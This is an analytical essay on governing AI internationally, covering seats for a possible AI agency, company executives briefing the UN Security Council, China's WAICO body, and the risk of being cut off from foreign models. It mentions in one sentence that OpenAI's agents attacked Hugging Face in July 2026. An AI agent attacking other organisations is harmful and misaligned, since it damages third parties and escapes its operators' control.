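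In Shanghai in July 2026, António Guterres argued for universal membership, saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Universal membership also has a practical purpose, since inspectors will need a government's help if they cannot find small groups of chips on its territory from outside.

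The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies and telecoms, allocates Council seats by region, with no test of technical leadership. In November 2026 its members elected a 48-seat Council, with 13 seats for Africa and 13 for Asia and Australasia, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). South Africa, the United States and China won places. Russia is not among the five members for Eastern Europe and northern Asia.

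Although the ITU can work without Russia on its Council, an AI agency could not work without the United States and China, and elections would not guarantee either of them a seat. It would make sense to reserve seats for them because they would have to accept most of the inspections, rather than because they are "advanced". Elected members could still hold the majority.

But reserved seats would let the two powers judge themselves. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention has a partial remedy, which the IPS Journal article recommends for AI. A technical body assesses each country, and members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot block it alone. An ally could still block it, but only openly.

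Governments would also have to decide whom to send. The IPS Journal article contrasts AI with banking, where the Basel Committee brings together officials who do roughly the same job at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. Without equivalent officials for AI, many states would probably send diplomats, as most did to the IAEA's first Board.

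### Companies in the room

The main argument for including the companies is that they know their models better than any government does. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". He proposed that governments build up their own expertise, which would also make them less dependent on what companies choose to tell them.

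The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for going further. Each country sends four voting delegates: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. But the workers' delegates partly serve to balance the employers'. If AI companies had votes, somebody would have to decide who should balance them. Candidates could include their customers, their staff or people whose jobs the models might replace.

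Three of the four outside speakers came from companies when the Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026. According to the Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was due to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

The IPS Journal article criticises this list because, apart from the representatives of member countries, no women and nobody from a developing state or civil society spoke. The Council could have partly corrected this by inviting Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate who co-chairs the scientific panel with Bengio. The article also objects that the speakers called for a pause while racing to build stronger models.

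The year before, no company executives were among the expected speakers. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford.

A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control* said the aim of the 2026 briefing was to show the practical risks of losing control of AI. The heads of OpenAI and Hugging Face could speak about a real case, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. This was a reason to invite them, but it did not justify excluding everyone else.

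The executives supported some government involvement. Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing and international reports of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Delangue thought the biggest risk was "asymmetry" between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and recommended open models as part of the answer. His company distributes such models, so he had a commercial interest in this advice, though it may still be good.

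The choice of forum also narrowed the subject, because the Council deals with peace and security. According to the IPS Journal article, the briefings ignored jobs, wages and unequal access to technology. Governments had raised such issues in 2025. Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that only ten of the African Union's 55 members had the necessary rules for AI, according to Newsday.

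The UN Security Council would make a poor board for an AI agency, since the United States and China can both veto its decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any global regulator. Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, which suggests that a smaller group of states is more likely to govern an agency.

### What would other states be paid for?

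Unlike the states that renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, most states would have no frontier AI programme to give up. But they could agree to register large groups of chips and to turn away developers trying to escape the rules elsewhere. An agency would need nearly every country to do both, so even states without AI companies would have something to bargain with.

They have very little compute of their own. Khalid writes that only 32 countries, about a sixth of the UN's members, host advanced, specialised data centres. He puts Africa and Latin America together at less than 3 per cent of the world's computing capacity, although about a quarter of the world's people live there. He gives no sources for these figures, so they are best treated as approximate.

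More data centres would not necessarily make these countries independent. Khalid warns that a country could supply the land, water and electricity for a foreign company's data centre and get little of its computing power.

Users who depend on another country's AI models can lose access to them, as happened in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two frontier models, and Anthropic suspended both. Zeeshan Ahmad describes the order in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune. International universities and multinational companies were using the models, and by several accounts such controls had never before been applied to commercial models already in use. The United States restored access at the end of the month.

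Gabriel Accascina writes that Anthropic's most capable model went offline for everyone, which suggests that Americans lost access too. Perhaps the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

The interruption showed that one government could cut off users around the world almost at once, although it was short and many users could presumably switch to another model. Nuclear suppliers have less immediate power. When the United States stopped supplying fuel for South Africa's SAFARI-1 reactor, South Africa still had the fuel already in the country, whereas a model that runs on somebody else's computers can stop working the same day.

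Ahmad compares this with Atoms for Peace, which he misdates to April 1953. He argues that Washington leased nuclear expertise rather than really sharing it, and could end the lease. This description fits the direct American agreements of the 1950s better than the IAEA, whose Statute limits the political conditions the agency can attach to aid.

The United States is again offering direct deals. It wants to export a complete package of American chips, models and software to partners that accept its terms. Ahmad reports that in February 2026 Kratsios rejected multilateral governance in favour of such deals. A future AI agency could therefore open, as the IAEA did, after many of the countries it was meant to help had made deals with a great power.

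### The organisation in Shanghai

China is making its offer through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

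Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed on 31 July, as reported in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The total later reached 38.

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). It is not a UN agency, although Guterres attended the launch and the members say they will use the UN as their central forum.

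The agreement binds a state that has signed it only once that state's government approves it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November, making China the first of the 38 founders to do so, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government had approved it by 18 November and that Russia's foreign ministry then had to notify China, which keeps the treaty's records.

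The date the treaty itself takes effect is less clear. The Russian website Klerk.ru gives 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it may have confused the two.

WAICO's functions include aligning technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Its functions do not include inspection, so WAICO resembles the IAEA in promoting technology but not in checking how states use it.

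WAICO is easy to join because members do not have to change their political system or open a data centre to inspectors. Iran, which is resisting nuclear inspections, called for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to computing power and models at WAICO's first summit in November, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

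So far China has promised training more clearly than compute. President Xi Jinping offered developing states 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about 26 for each founding member if only founding members received them. The places could help a small government train its officials, but they would not make up for a shortage of chips.

China is also the host and will manage the organisation's work while it gets started, according to its foreign ministry spokesman in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026). Members that want to depend less on Washington could end up depending more on Beijing. Having both offers still helps them, because each power then has a reason to improve its terms. Developing states used Cold War competition in a similar way to get research reactors.

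### Can countries manage without frontier models?

The UN's scientific panel argued in November that countries can often gain AI capacity without frontier models. Its brief, summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), describes three options: use existing systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build new ones. A country could make a useful language model at modest cost from an open model, rented compute and carefully chosen local data.

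The panel thinks the economy-wide gains from frontier models are still uncertain. It also says well-managed data is the part countries can reuse most, but that this data currently attracts the least investment. Khalid reaches a similar conclusion and thinks poorer countries should concentrate on farming, water and medical diagnosis instead of building large general-purpose models.

This is sensible advice for a health ministry that wants to read X-rays. A smaller model on the ministry's own computers would also have kept working through the suspension in June. But the country would still depend on foreign developers for new models and foreign suppliers for chips.

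The argument is weaker for security. Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used AI to defend itself against AI. A country with good models for crops and X-rays could still be unable to protect its hospitals from an attacker with a frontier model. It may therefore reasonably ask for more than the panel's brief suggests.

### Would sharing spread the danger?

It depends mostly on what governments share and whether the supplier can take it back.

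| What a country receives | Can the supplier take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Results, such as a new vaccine or a flood forecast | No | Usually very little |
| A downloaded model for one task | No | Low for crops or X-rays, higher for designing viruses |
| Use of a frontier model over the internet | Yes, at once | Misuse that the supplier fails to notice |
| Rented compute | Yes | Secret training of a prohibited model |
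| The weights of a frontier model | No | Users can copy it and remove its safeguards |

Downloading a model protects a country from a sudden order in Washington because nobody can switch the model off, but that also means nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. An agency could share results and most specialised models freely, but it would have to keep the most capable models on supervised computers.

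Training people in AI is probably safer than training them in nuclear technology was, since American training helped South Africa progress towards uranium enrichment. AI researchers already publish many of their methods, and large-scale compute is harder to get than training. But the strictest proposals would restrict AI research itself, so an agency enforcing them would have to limit what it taught.

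Refusing to share has risks too. A country that cannot get supervised access may buy from a less careful supplier or use an open model without supervision. This argument for sharing is more convincing for a model on a supervised computer than it was for American reactor exports in the 1950s, because the model's supplier can still cut off a user who misuses it.

Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which eligible members can buy if their normal supply fails. An AI agency could address the fear of being cut off in a similar way, by renting computing capacity in several countries and running approved models there for members that lose access for political reasons. It could set the conditions for access in advance and let inspectors, not the supplier's government, decide whether a member had broken them.

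Such a reserve would be harder to maintain than a store of uranium. Chips go out of date within a few years, so the agency would have to keep replacing them and would need money that donors could not withhold at will. It would also need the United States to promise not to use export controls to block the chips or models. Without that promise, an order like the one in June could shut down the reserve as well.
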